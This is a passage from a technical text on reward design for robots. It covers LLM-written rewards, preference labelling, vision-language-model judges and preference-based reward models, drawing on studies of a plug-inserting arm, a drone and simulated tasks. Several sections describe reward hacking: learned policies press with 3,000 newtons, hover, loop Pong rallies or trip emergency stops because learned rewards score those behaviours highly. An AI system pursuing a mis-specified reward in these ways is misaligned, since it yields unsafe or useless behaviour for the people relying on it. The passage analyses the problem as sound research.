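The second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a task closer to an engineer's job. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander to match the preferences of an expert, who had judged 148 pairs of clips. Five saw only the clips' returns, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time in the first group and 63% in the second. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is very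 uncertain.

Ranking checks can also miss a reward that tolerates too much risk. With the penalty of 0.2 on force above 10 newtons, the plug reward puts all the rollouts in the right order. But it gives the same average return, −10, to hovering and to a policy that slams the plug 13 times out of 14 and inserts it carefully once. Knox and colleagues call this kind of balance an indifference point and recommend comparing it with the risk people would accept.

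If the owner tolerates at most one slam in 100 attempts, a slam must have a return of about −1,300. This requires a penalty of about 14.5 per newton, but that penalty also gives a good insertion into a tight socket a return of −720. The same weight cannot both deter slams sufficiently and reward good insertions into tight sockets. A hard limit on force, enforced outside the reward, avoids this conflict.

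### Whether reward design has to be expensive

Papers on preference learning often start from the premise that rewards are costly to design. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) write that tuning a reward for a walking robot depends heavily on expert knowledge and imposes substantial costs. The moon-lander study offers some support, since participants changed the weights 50 times on average without the coefficient and 44 times with it. But each change only rescored existing clips and required no training. Changes become expensive when each one requires another run on the robot.

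When a task has a clear finish, the engineer can often skip tuning the reward function. Liu and colleagues and Amin and colleagues both trained real robots using demonstrations and a simple success or failure label for each episode. Amin and colleagues' espresso task involved 843 runs. If each label takes five seconds, labelling them all takes about 70 minutes, compared with an estimated 47 hours of robot time. This suggests that reward design need not take up much of a project's time.

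The label covers only the outcome, though, so a careful insertion and a slam both get a 1. Adding a time penalty gives slamming the higher reward again, so the engineer still has to account for force separately.

A learned success detector can replace the person who gives the labels. It is a classifier that uses the final camera images, or a whole video, to classify an attempt as a success or a failure. Someone has to label examples to train it, including near misses such as a half-inserted plug. Even a small error rate matters early in training. Suppose 1% of 1,000 early attempts succeed and the detector wrongly passes 2% of the failures. It then rewards ten real successes and about 20 failures, so the policy learns mostly from failures. People therefore have to keep checking the attempts the detector passes.

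Progress models such as RoboReward score how far along the robot is in its task. Like shaping, they can give feedback before the first success, but they don't need a hand-written distance formula. If the robot is rewarded at every step for its level of progress, it can gain by lingering just short of the goal. Using the score as the potential Φ removes most of that incentive, but doesn't help if the model misjudges progress.

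Both kinds of model depend on the outcome being visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two authors watched clips of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated fairly well with the official scores on tabletop manipulation (0.78), but less on assistive care (0.36), where contact force matters, and on humanoid tasks (0.26), where speed is hard to judge from an awkward gait. The paper hypothesizes that a vision-language model will struggle wherever people do, and recommends giving it measurements such as speed as well as images. A plug that hides its own pins presents a similar problem, and a force reading would probably help more than another camera.

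### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward function. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2024. It gives a language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and the model writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the function whose policy scores best, and shows the model how each term's value changed during training. The model then revises that function, and the cycle repeats.

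In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used Eureka to generate eight rewards and trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. At the plug arm's rate of ten steps per second, those eight million steps would take over nine days of continuous motion, not counting resets, so the method needs a simulator. It also needs someone to write a program that scores success.

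Later systems relax some of these demands. CARD (2025) reduces the number of training runs by testing new rewards on stored rollouts and discarding those that fail to rank successes above failures. REvolve (2025) can use human preferences to decide which rewards to keep. RDA (2026) replaces the scoring program with a vision-language model that looks at frames from a rollout.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such methods with equal training budgets, all in simulation. REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on humanoid tasks, and the rest were hard to tell apart. The team tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. These were mostly simple, such as keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked. Each further round of revision helped less, probably because the language models mainly adjusted weights, as human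 designers do.

According to the paper, rewards written this way typically far surpass human-written ones in benchmark scores. The team also watched what the policies did. In a simulated care task, one policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned over 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. This was partly due to the benchmark's own rewards, since scripted figures that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well.

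The two raters were among the paper's authors, but few people would dispute the 3,000 newtons. The raters also found incorrect task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome from the automated judge. Language models have made the formula much easier to write and tune, at least where a good simulator exists. People still have to state the task correctly, choose what to measure and look at the result.

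Style remains difficult with any of these methods. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) found that hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human comparisons are an alternative, but people agree less about style than about task completion. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a simulated robot had completed its task, and at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally.

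## Collecting comparisons

An engineer who wants a robot to insert parts gently but cannot write a formula for gentleness can show people two recordings and ask which they prefer. This requires producing the recordings, choosing which pairs to show and finding out how far to trust the answers.

### From rollout to label

Collecting comparisons starts with rollouts, such as 100 recorded attempts by the arm to insert the plug, some good and some bad. Software cuts them into segments, because an annotator can judge a short clip faster than a whole attempt, and the judgment shows more precisely what the annotator liked.

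Clips can also be too short. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, used automatically labelled clips to train a simulated arm to place a nut on a rod. The arm succeeded 54% of the time with 100-step clips and 71% with 150-step clips. In another experiment, they paired only clips that began at nearly the same stage of the task. For the plug, this avoids unfairly comparing a clip that starts 20 cm from the socket with one that starts 1 cm away.

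After the annotator watches both clips, it helps to offer four answers: left, right, equally good and cannot tell. A tie between two clean insertions is evidence that they deserve the same reward, while "cannot tell" may only mean that the gripper blocked the camera. Ties are usually coded as 0.5, which trains a reward model to score both clips alike. That code is wrong for a blocked view, which gives no evidence that the clips are equally good.

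To check consistency, the software can repeat a tenth of the pairs later with left and right swapped. If an annotator errs at random on a fraction e of the answers, two answers to the same pair agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 82% suggests an error rate of about 10%, and 68% suggests about 20%. The check misses any mistake the annotator makes both times.

Labelling time depends on the clips. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had 12 people compare complete pick-and-place runs. The participants took 15.4 minutes on average for 36 pairs, or about 26 seconds per pair. Kadokawa and colleagues measured about 7 seconds per answer for videos of a walking robot.

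### Who ran the clips

Each clip has to be executed before annotators can compare it. At 20 seconds per attempt and 30 seconds per reset, 100 plug-insertion rollouts take 83 minutes of robot time before labelling begins. Some of those rollouts also have to be bad, because an annotator can prefer a careful insertion to a slam only if the arm slams the plug at least once, which on a real arm scratches the socket.

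| Clips from | What ran | Who bore the risk | What can mislead the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | The arm, for this project | The robot's owner and anyone nearby | A poor camera angle |
| Simulator | A physics program | Nobody, until the policy moves to a real arm | Contact that looks wrong or is too forgiving |
| Existing log | A robot, some time ago | Whoever made the recordings | Missing behaviour, including hazards that nobody recorded |
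| Learned model | A prediction network | Whoever recorded its training data | A convincing video of something that would not happen |

Logs and learned models cost money to produce, but that cost is easy to overlook when another group paid it or the same team paid it earlier from a different budget. Using them adds no wear or danger during labelling. The risk returns when the trained policy runs on the robot, as it eventually must.

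### How many answers it takes

A choice between two clips has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. This limits how fast anyone can learn from comparisons. There are 100! ways to order 100 rollouts, and k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them, so a full ranking needs at least 525 answers in the worst case (log₂(100!) ≈ 524.8). Inserting each rollout into a sorted list by binary search gets close to this limit, with at most 573 comparisons. Comparing every pair would take 4,950. At 26 seconds each, 525 comparisons take 3.8 hours.

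Mistakes raise the number quickly. If a fraction e of the answers is wrong at random, each one carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If 10% of answers are wrong, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and the ranking needs about 990 answers. If 30% are wrong, that limit falls to 0.12 bits, and the ranking needs about 4,400.

Training a policy rarely requires a full ranking. Finding the best of 100 rollouts takes 99 error-free comparisons, and a reward model can apply what it learned from one pair to similar clips. The number of comparisons needed depends more on how many aspects of behaviour matter. In Kadokawa and colleagues' experiments, the number of questions tended to grow as the target expanded from two measured features (body height and tilt) to six that also described the gait.

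### Choosing which pairs to show

Many answers are wasted when pairs of clips are chosen at random, because the reward model could already have predicted some of the choices and some clips are too alike for anyone to choose between them. Active query selection is meant to avoid both kinds of pair.

A simple rule is to pick the pair whose answer is hardest to predict with the current reward model, but a prediction of 50% can have two causes. Suppose the plug arm's owner is equally likely to care about speed or gentleness. An owner who cares about speed prefers a slam to a careful insertion 95% of the time, and one who cares about gentleness prefers it 5% of the time. The overall prediction is 50% because the owner's priority is unknown. The prediction is also 50% for two nearly identical insertions, because neither kind of owner could tell them apart.

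Information gain separates these cases. It measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward:

H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

Here w stands for the unknown reward weights and H for the entropy, or uncertainty, of the current belief about them. The gain is about 0.71 bits from comparing the slam with the careful insertion, and zero from comparing the lookalikes.

Ensemble disagreement is an approximation that takes less computation. The software trains several reward networks from different random starts and picks pairs on which their predictions differ. A pair is probably worth asking about if three networks estimate the chance that the left clip wins at 10%, 50% and 90%, but probably not if all three estimate it at 50%.

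All these rules need good candidates to choose from. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the rules fail because they pick old clips that no longer resemble the policy's current behaviour. Their method favours clips that the current policy is likely to produce. This keeps the questions relevant, but clips from one policy tend to look alike.

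DAPPER, Kadokawa and colleagues' method, addresses that problem by comparing different policies. After every ten questions it trains a new policy from scratch, so that the new behaviour isn't just a small variation on the old. A separate network learns from past "can't decide" answers to predict whether a person could rank two policies. DAPPER uses this prediction to choose pairs and adds it to the reward during training, which pushes each new policy to behave recognisably differently from its predecessors.

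DAPPER needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods on a simulated four-legged robot, though still hundreds. A script answered them by calculating which policy was closer to a target posture, and returned "can't decide" when the difference was below a threshold. Five people answered 105 questions each, but only to help set that threshold. They couldn't decide on about 60% of the most similar pairs and could always decide once the difference was large enough. Nobody has yet shown the tenfold saving with human annotators.

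The saving also requires more interaction. Each new policy trains for 300 rounds of 128 episodes with 128 steps each, or 4.9 million steps. At the robot's 50 steps per second, that is 27 hours of motion for ten answers, which a person can give in 70 seconds. The trade-off makes sense in the simulator, which runs these steps in about 12 minutes, but not on a physical robot.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the scene as well as the behaviours to compare. It models the reward as a weighted sum of a few known features, such as path length and how often a cup of coffee passes over a laptop. It samples several sets of weights that fit the answers so far, plans the best path for each set, and picks the two paths with the highest information gain. It also searches for the layout that makes the comparison most informative, for instance by moving objects around the table. With the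 plug, a fast policy and a gentle one might behave almost identically if the socket is loose, but a tight socket would show the difference.

In this study, 25 real people answered the questions. With each method, they compared six pairs of simulated paths per task, drawn as arrows over a picture of the scene. The robot stayed still until the questions were over. With CRED, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for carrying the coffee and 0.78 for crossing a town. The correlations were 0.75 and 0.57 with random paths in random layouts, and 0.51 and 0.38 with a method that asks about variations on its current best guess. The difference between CRED and random paths on the coffee task was not statistically significant.

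Participants also found CRED's questions easier. However, Tung and colleagues had told them what to prefer, for example to keep the cup away from electronics, so the study measures how well six questions convey a preference that is already clear to the person answering. It also reports accuracy only for a fixed number of questions, so it doesn't show how many labels CRED saves. Six answers can distinguish at most 64 possibilities, which was enough because the rewards had only four or five weights, but a reward network that takes camera images as input has far more to learn.

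Active selection can also do worse than random pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared pairs chosen by disagreement with random ones on 12 simulated tasks. One algorithm did much worse with the chosen pairs on two tasks, including turning a pen with a simulated hand. Running a batch of random pairs alongside the selected ones is a useful way to check whether selection is helping. The paper also used crowd-sourced labels in a separate test, and notes that they may mix several people's preferences, which the algorithms may struggle to capture.

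### What annotators miss and where they differ

All 12 of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees put either safety or efficiency first when they compared robot runs. Yet video does not show contact force or power use, which bear directly on these criteria. The participants would have considered both quantities if the interface had provided them. For a plug-inserting arm with a force sensor, the interface can easily show the peak force under each clip. Without that figure, an annotator may well choose the 30-step run that slams the plug in over the careful 70-step insertion every time.

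Participants' standards also shift during a session. One participant first treated knocking a can over as a serious fault because he thought the robot wouldn't be able to pick it up. Then he saw the robot deliberately push a can down and grasp it, and he changed his mind, so his earlier and later labels followed different rules. Showing participants varied clips before the real questions start should reduce this.

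Lyu and colleagues built an interface for comparing pairs of videos. It shows varied pairs early, marks key moments in each video, highlights unusual values and monitors consistency. In a study with 42 people who labelled 105 pairs each, those using the interface were more consistent than those using a plain side-by-side display, but took significantly longer.

Annotators' error rates vary widely. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) put its annotators' error rate at 5 to 10%. Simulated errors at that rate made little difference in most games but severely hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels for the pen-turning hand with the simulator's reward and found that the labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another.

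The paper calls this noise, but random labels would be wrong only 50% of the time. The 60% error rate suggests that people were judging something other than what the reward measures, such as how natural the hand looked. If so, the labels may accurately reflect what people wanted, even though they are a poor guide to the benchmark score.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and better instructions can reduce it. Disagreement that reflects people's own beliefs and experience is information, and averaging it away hides that there is no single right answer. *AlignDiff* (2023) shows both kinds in one task. Three annotators judged the same 100 pairs of videos and agreed closely on concrete attributes, for which they had detailed guidelines, but less on which movement looked more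 human. For a question like that, the team has to decide whose taste the robot should follow.

Researchers often test their methods on scripted judges because people are slow and expensive. These scripts can imitate some human failings. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), for example, generates 100 artificial annotators that differ in randomness, short-sightedness and rate of mistakes. Such tests expose fragile methods. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) found that existing methods got substantially worse when the judge made mistakes on similar clips, and that training a varied population of agents made these mistakes less harmful. But a scripted judge still calculates its answers from the true reward, so it doesn't reproduce a person's failure to notice a force that the camera doesn't show, unless someone programs that in.

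### Letting a model judge

A vision-language model can replace the annotator. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early version, gives the model a written goal and two camera images. The model describes both images and compares how well they meet the goal. A second prompt turns this analysis into a label, and the software discards pairs with no discernible difference. The labels train a reward model while the policy continues training and supplies new images.

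RL-VLM-F needs no human annotator, but it still needs rollouts. Wang and colleagues ran it on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and folding a cloth, where it beat earlier ways of getting rewards from pretrained models. It compares single images, which suits tasks whose result is easy to see, but a plug that the arm slammed in can look the same afterwards as one that it inserted gently. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling to images from an existing dataset, which avoids new rollouts.

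PLARE also uses recorded data, but compares clips. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) show Google's Gemini the first, middle and last frame of each clip. They then train the policy directly on Gemini's labels, using a contrastive loss that needs no reward model. The table compares the results on four simulated tasks with those of a policy trained on labels from the simulator's true reward.

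| Task | Gemini's labels that were correct | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 85% | 87% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69% | 66% | 84% |
| Slide a plate | 81% | 59% | 57% |
| Open a door | 70% | 71% | 85% |

On average, PLARE succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 62% for a version of RL-VLM-F trained on the same labels and 52% for simply imitating the recordings. Leaving out pairs that Gemini called equal helped on all four tasks. Luu and colleagues also trained a real arm to lift a banana and open a drawer, using 100 recorded episodes and 1,000 comparisons per task. PLARE again did best, although each method got only ten test runs. A person had steered the arm through the recorded episodes, so collecting them still took a modest amount of robot time.

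PGPG, which Luu, Ton and colleagues tested with different clip lengths, does not use a language model. It compares the camera images in a rollout with those in a few demonstrations and estimates at each step how much of the demonstrated sequence the robot has completed in the right order. The software labels the clip with more progress as the preferred one, or discards the pair if the scores are too close.

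As with potential-based shaping, clips should be compared by how much progress changes from start to end. If one ten-step clip shows the plug resting at 80% progress throughout and another shows it advancing from 10% to 50%, summing the progress at each step gives 8 for the idle clip and roughly 3 for the useful one. Subtracting the start from the end gives 0 and 0.4, which correctly ranks the useful clip higher. On a simulated cube-lifting task, a policy trained on summed scores succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on differences.

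The largest PGPG experiment started from GR00T N1.7, a pretrained VLA, with five demonstrations and 20 rollouts for each of ten long household tasks. The software turned these into 47,878 labelled pairs. A person would have needed 93 hours to label them at 7 seconds each. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%, compared with 64.8% from imitating the demonstrations and successful rollouts. Success on one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, stayed near zero. All 20 of its rollouts had failed, and ranking the failures did not teach the policy how to do the task.

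These results all come from simulation. Luu and colleagues expect trouble when something blocks the camera and when a task requires going backwards. Both apply to a jammed plug, which the arm has to pull out a little before it can try again.

### Errors that do not average out

Using a model as the judge saves human time. Gemini answered PLARE's 10,000 questions per task in about ten hours, unsupervised. A person would have needed between 19 and 71 hours at the speeds measured above. The main drawback is the kind of mistakes the model makes.

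If a judge errs at random on 20% of pairs, most labels for every kind of pair are still correct, and collecting more makes the right preference clearer. But if the 20% consists of every pair that compares a slam with a careful insertion, the reward model learns to score slamming higher, and more labels reinforce the error. PLARE's results are consistent with this. Gemini labelled 70% of pairs correctly for both the drawer and the door, but its mistakes lowered success by 2 points on the drawer and 14 on the door. Each figure comes from only four training runs, so part of the gap could be chance.

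Some systematic errors have nothing to do with the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) presented every pair of images to small vision-language models in both orders. On four robot tasks, at least 80% of the preferences were for the image shown second. At most 40% of the labels can therefore have come from pairs where the model chose the same image both times. Asking in both orders and keeping only the consistent answers removes this bias but doubles the number of queries.

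Models also tend to answer when they should abstain. Kadokawa and colleagues found that GPT-5 rarely chose "can't decide", so they had to add a statistical test to the prompt. With the test, 62% of its labels were correct for pairs from a single policy and 85% for DAPPER's more distinct pairs. The robot reached its target posture only with DAPPER's pairs. Choosing clearer pairs therefore helps both human and model judges.

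Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than these, but a model's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more than 70% accurate on every task, while some small open models matched or beat that on certain tasks and did poorly on others. The reference labels in these tests came from simulators or scripts, so the tests don't measure how well a model would match human preferences.

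A team can estimate how often people agree with the model on its own robot by having them label 200 of the model's pairs. This takes between 23 and 86 minutes and gives the rate of agreement to within about six or seven percentage points. The annotators need the force readings as well as the video, or they will miss the same things the model misses. Sorting the disagreements by type, such as slams, jams and blocked views, shows whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in the behaviour that matters most.

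## Fitting a reward to comparisons and training against it

Most methods turn comparisons into rewards by training a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred behavior in each comparison higher. The policy then trains on these scores as it would on a reward formula written by an engineer.

### The loop

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system set the pattern that most later methods follow. With the plug arm, it would work like this:

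1. The arm runs its current policy and records the rollouts. The first ones mostly show random movement.
2. Software cuts the rollouts into clips of equal length and picks pairs, and an annotator labels them.
3. The reward model assigns a reward to each step of each clip. Software adds these up, turns the difference between the two totals into a predicted preference with the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts the network so that the annotator's actual choices become more probable.
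4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible, which takes more rollouts.
5. Those rollouts supply new clips, and the cycle repeats.

The adjustment in step 3 minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A)]

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose clip A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the annotator prefers a careful clip to a slam, but the model gives the careful clip a total of 2 and the slam 3. The model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the totals to 2.6 and 2.3, the probability rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.55. A model that gave each clip in every pair a 50% chance of being chosen would have a loss of 0.69.

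The label doesn't show which moment of the slam was bad. Each adjustment raises the reward for the whole preferred clip and lowers it for the whole rejected one, including the harmless approach to the socket. Over many pairs, harmless approaches appear in both preferred and rejected clips, so their adjustments roughly cancel, while hard contact appears mostly in rejected clips. But if every slam in the data also starts from the left of the table, a reward that penalizes force and one that penalizes being on the left fit the labels equally well.

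Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards. They trained an ensemble of reward networks, each on a different random sample of the labels, and averaged their outputs. For each network, they held out about 37% of the labels to check whether it was merely memorising its training pairs. They requested most labels early, halving the rate of requests each time the number of steps doubled. This gave the policy a usable reward from the start and left some labels for behaviour it discovered later.

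### Few labels, many steps

Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human labels per task. Their contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 labels represent at most an hour of work. Training the policies took much more simulated time. For example, they taught a simulated car in the video game Enduro to keep level with other cars using about 1,300 labels, which took one to two hours of labelling, and 4 million frames, which is 18.5 hours of driving at the console's 60 frames a second.

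The team estimated that an Atari training run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. But each policy practised for the equivalent of 926 hours, and paying someone the same wage to watch a physical robot for that long would cost about $6,700.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels and steps needed. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn from the current policy's rollouts and then discard them, because the rewards attached to old rollouts go out of date whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE keeps every rollout and recalculates all the stored rewards after each update to the reward model. This takes computing time but no new interaction, and it means old rollouts can still improve the policy.

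PEBBLE's other change is to explore before asking anything. For its first 10,000 steps, the policy earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest stored state)

The annotator then sees varied behaviour in the first comparisons instead of aimless twitching. The plug arm would need only 17 minutes of motion for this stage. But the exploration reward is also high for unfamiliar states such as pressing hard against the table, so the arm would need a force limit from the start.

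In simulation, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks with 1,400 scripted labels. The older method did not match its own true-reward baseline even with 2,100. Lee and colleagues also labelled clips themselves, spending no more than an hour on any behaviour. They taught a one-legged figure to do a backflip with 50 labels, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Neither team measured how few labels would have been enough, so this difference only suggests that PEBBLE needs fewer.

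In another of their experiments, a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 human labels, it learned to walk on both.

### An acrobatic drone

Merk and colleagues applied the method to a physical 220-gram drone, which they wanted to fly powerloops, or continuous vertical circles. Their hand-written reward increased with speed along a target circle and subtracted penalties for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands.

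To train without that formula, one person compared 1,064 pairs of simulated clips, each 1.25 seconds long. When the person answered "I can't tell", the software discarded the pair and showed another, which left 1,000 labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

The 60.7% agreement mentioned earlier comes from these labels. The annotator had also designed the hand-written reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain why the annotator's choices matched that reward on only 561 of the 924 pairs not called a tie. Merk and colleagues argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by qualities such as smoothness and timing that are hard to express step by step. That is plausible, but 60.7% may exaggerate the mismatch. The software picked many of the pairs because the reward networks' predictions differed, and those were probably closer calls than average. The study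 also didn't measure how often the annotator would give the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from the annotator's own inconsistency.

The team's method, REC, trains five reward networks and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with one that takes their disagreement into account:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is the average predicted return of a clip, σ is its uncertainty, calculated from the spread of the five predictions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two clips have average returns of 6 and 5 and each σ is 1, the probability is 76%. If each σ is 5, it falls to 56%. REC also adds a random bonus to the reward. The bonus tends to be larger where the networks disagree, so the drone tries manoeuvres whose reward isn't yet clear from the labels. Before each retraining, REC resets the network that did worst on the newest labels.

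Merk and colleagues trained REC on scripted labels calculated from the hand-written reward, then scored the resulting policy on that same reward. REC reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on the reward, while Preference PPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, reached 55.2%. These averages come from three training runs per method, and the runs varied widely, with scores of 382 ± 81 for REC and 239 ± 158 for Preference PPO. The gap is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance. On a simulated walking figure, where the runs varied less, REC's lead of 815 to 719 is more convincing.

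The 88.4% is also weak evidence of how well REC learns from human labels. It measures how well REC recovers a formula that ranked four pairs out of ten differently from its designer. The policy trained on human labels has no comparable score, because there was no formula for what the annotator wanted.

All the policies, including the one trained with Preference PPO, then flew powerloops on the real drone without further training, so the flights don't show that REC is better. The annotator also taught the drone a vertical figure-eight, for which nobody had written a reward, with REC's settings unchanged. This result is more useful, but it depends on one person's taste, and no other viewers judged the flights.

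The learning took place entirely in simulation, over 30 million steps. Merk and colleagues don't state the simulator's step rate, but at 50 steps a second, the rate at which the real drone receives commands, this would be about 167 hours of flight. At 100 steps a second, it would be 83 hours. If a real drone's battery lasted five minutes, 167 hours would take about 2,000 charges, and the policy would be untrained for the first flights. By comparison, the annotator watched about 44 minutes of clips.

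Running the loop on a real drone would also leave the annotator waiting. The system collected new labels every 400,000 steps, which at 50 steps a second is more than two hours of flight between batches.

### Practising in a learned model

One way to cut interaction is to let the robot try actions in a learned model of the world first. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several networks to predict the next state, several to predict the reward and several to predict the long-run value of an action. Before every real action, a planner imagines 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions, keeps the best 64, generates new sequences similar to those and repeats the process, for six rounds in total. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan and then plans again. Each imagined sequence gets this score:

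Σ γᵗ(r + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂) + γᴴ(q + λ₃u₃)

The first part adds up the predicted reward r over the imagined steps, and the second adds the predicted value q of what follows after H steps. The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ measure how much the networks disagree about the reward, the next state and the value, and the λs set the weight of each term. Because disagreement raises the score, the planner favours actions that the networks should learn from. Once the labels run out, an ordinary policy network chooses the actions instead.

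Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated manipulation tasks with scripted labels, giving each method a million steps per task. UBP2's success rate, averaged over all of training, was 76.1%. The same planner without the bonuses or UBP2's way of picking pairs averaged 62.6%, and two methods without a world model averaged 60.8% and 61.6%. Learning early raises this average, and UBP2 reached high success sooner on nine of the ten tasks. It did less well on the hardest tasks, averaging 36% at sweeping an object into a hole and 30% at hammering. On a simulated running task with camera images, it did worse than a method without a world model.

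| Task | Preference labels | Interaction | Steps per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games, Christiano and colleagues | 5,500 | 50 million steps | 9,100 |
| Drone powerloop, Merk and colleagues | 1,000 | 30 million steps | 30,000 |
| Walking figure, Merk and colleagues | 1,000 | 4 million steps | 4,000 |
| Closing a door, Nabail and colleagues | 500 | 1 million steps | 2,000 |
| Hammering, Nabail and colleagues | 10,000 | 1 million steps | 100 |

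The table shows that the number of labels is a poor guide to the amount of interaction, but the tasks differ too much to rank the methods. Hammering has a low ratio because it used twenty times as many labels as the door task, not because it took fewer steps.

UBP2's million steps would still occupy the plug arm for 69.4 hours, including resets. A real arm might need fewer, since success often came well before the end, but nobody has tested UBP2 on one. The planner would also deliberately steer the arm towards unfamiliar situations. Nabail and colleagues tried the opposite after training, penalising disagreement instead of rewarding it. Average success fell from 78% to 31% at opening a drawer and from 36% to 6% at sweeping. They suspect that disagreement helps identify what is worth exploring but doesn't reliably measure risk. Reversing the sign of the bonus is therefore not enough to make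 UBP2 safe.

### Rewards that fit the labels but train the wrong behaviour

A reward model can fit every label and still produce a bad policy. The simplest cause is a constant added to the reward at every step. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine where zero lies, so a model that adds 0.5 per step fits the labels just as well as one that doesn't. The constant doesn't affect training if every episode has the same length, but it matters a great deal if some episodes end early.

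In the plug task, an episode ends when the plug seats or after 100 steps. Suppose it also ends if the arm trips an emergency stop. The table shows the return for three behaviours under the original reward and with a constant added or subtracted.

| Behaviour | Original reward | 0.5 added per step | 0.5 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the plug in 40 steps | 6 | 26 | −14 |
| Hover for 100 steps | −10 | 40 | −60 |
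| Trip the emergency stop after 5 steps | −0.5 | 2 | −3 |

The arm learns to insert the plug with the first reward, to hover for as long as possible with the second, and to trip the emergency stop immediately with the third.

Christiano and colleagues shifted the model's rewards to an average of zero, which sets the constant, but not necessarily to the right value. They also removed early endings from their tasks, partly because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. The plug arm could likewise hold the seated plug until step 100, which would add six seconds to a 40-step insertion, or 8.3 hours over 5,000 such episodes. An emergency stop still has to end the episode, so the designer must decide how much to penalize it. People could also compare some whole rollouts of different lengths. If an annotator prefers the 40-step insertion to 100 steps of hovering,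 that is evidence against the second reward.

A more general problem is that training favors whatever behavior the reward model scores highest, even when that score is a mistake. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies. The early labels came from clumsy play, so they gave little information about what a competent player should do next.

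Testing the reward model on held-out labels often fails to expose such faults, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated rollouts by mixing random actions into an expert policy, labelled 52,326 pairs with the true reward and fitted a reward model for each of three simulated tasks. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward.

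| Task | Held-out labels predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so the bad policy wasn't the result of a failure to optimize the reward.

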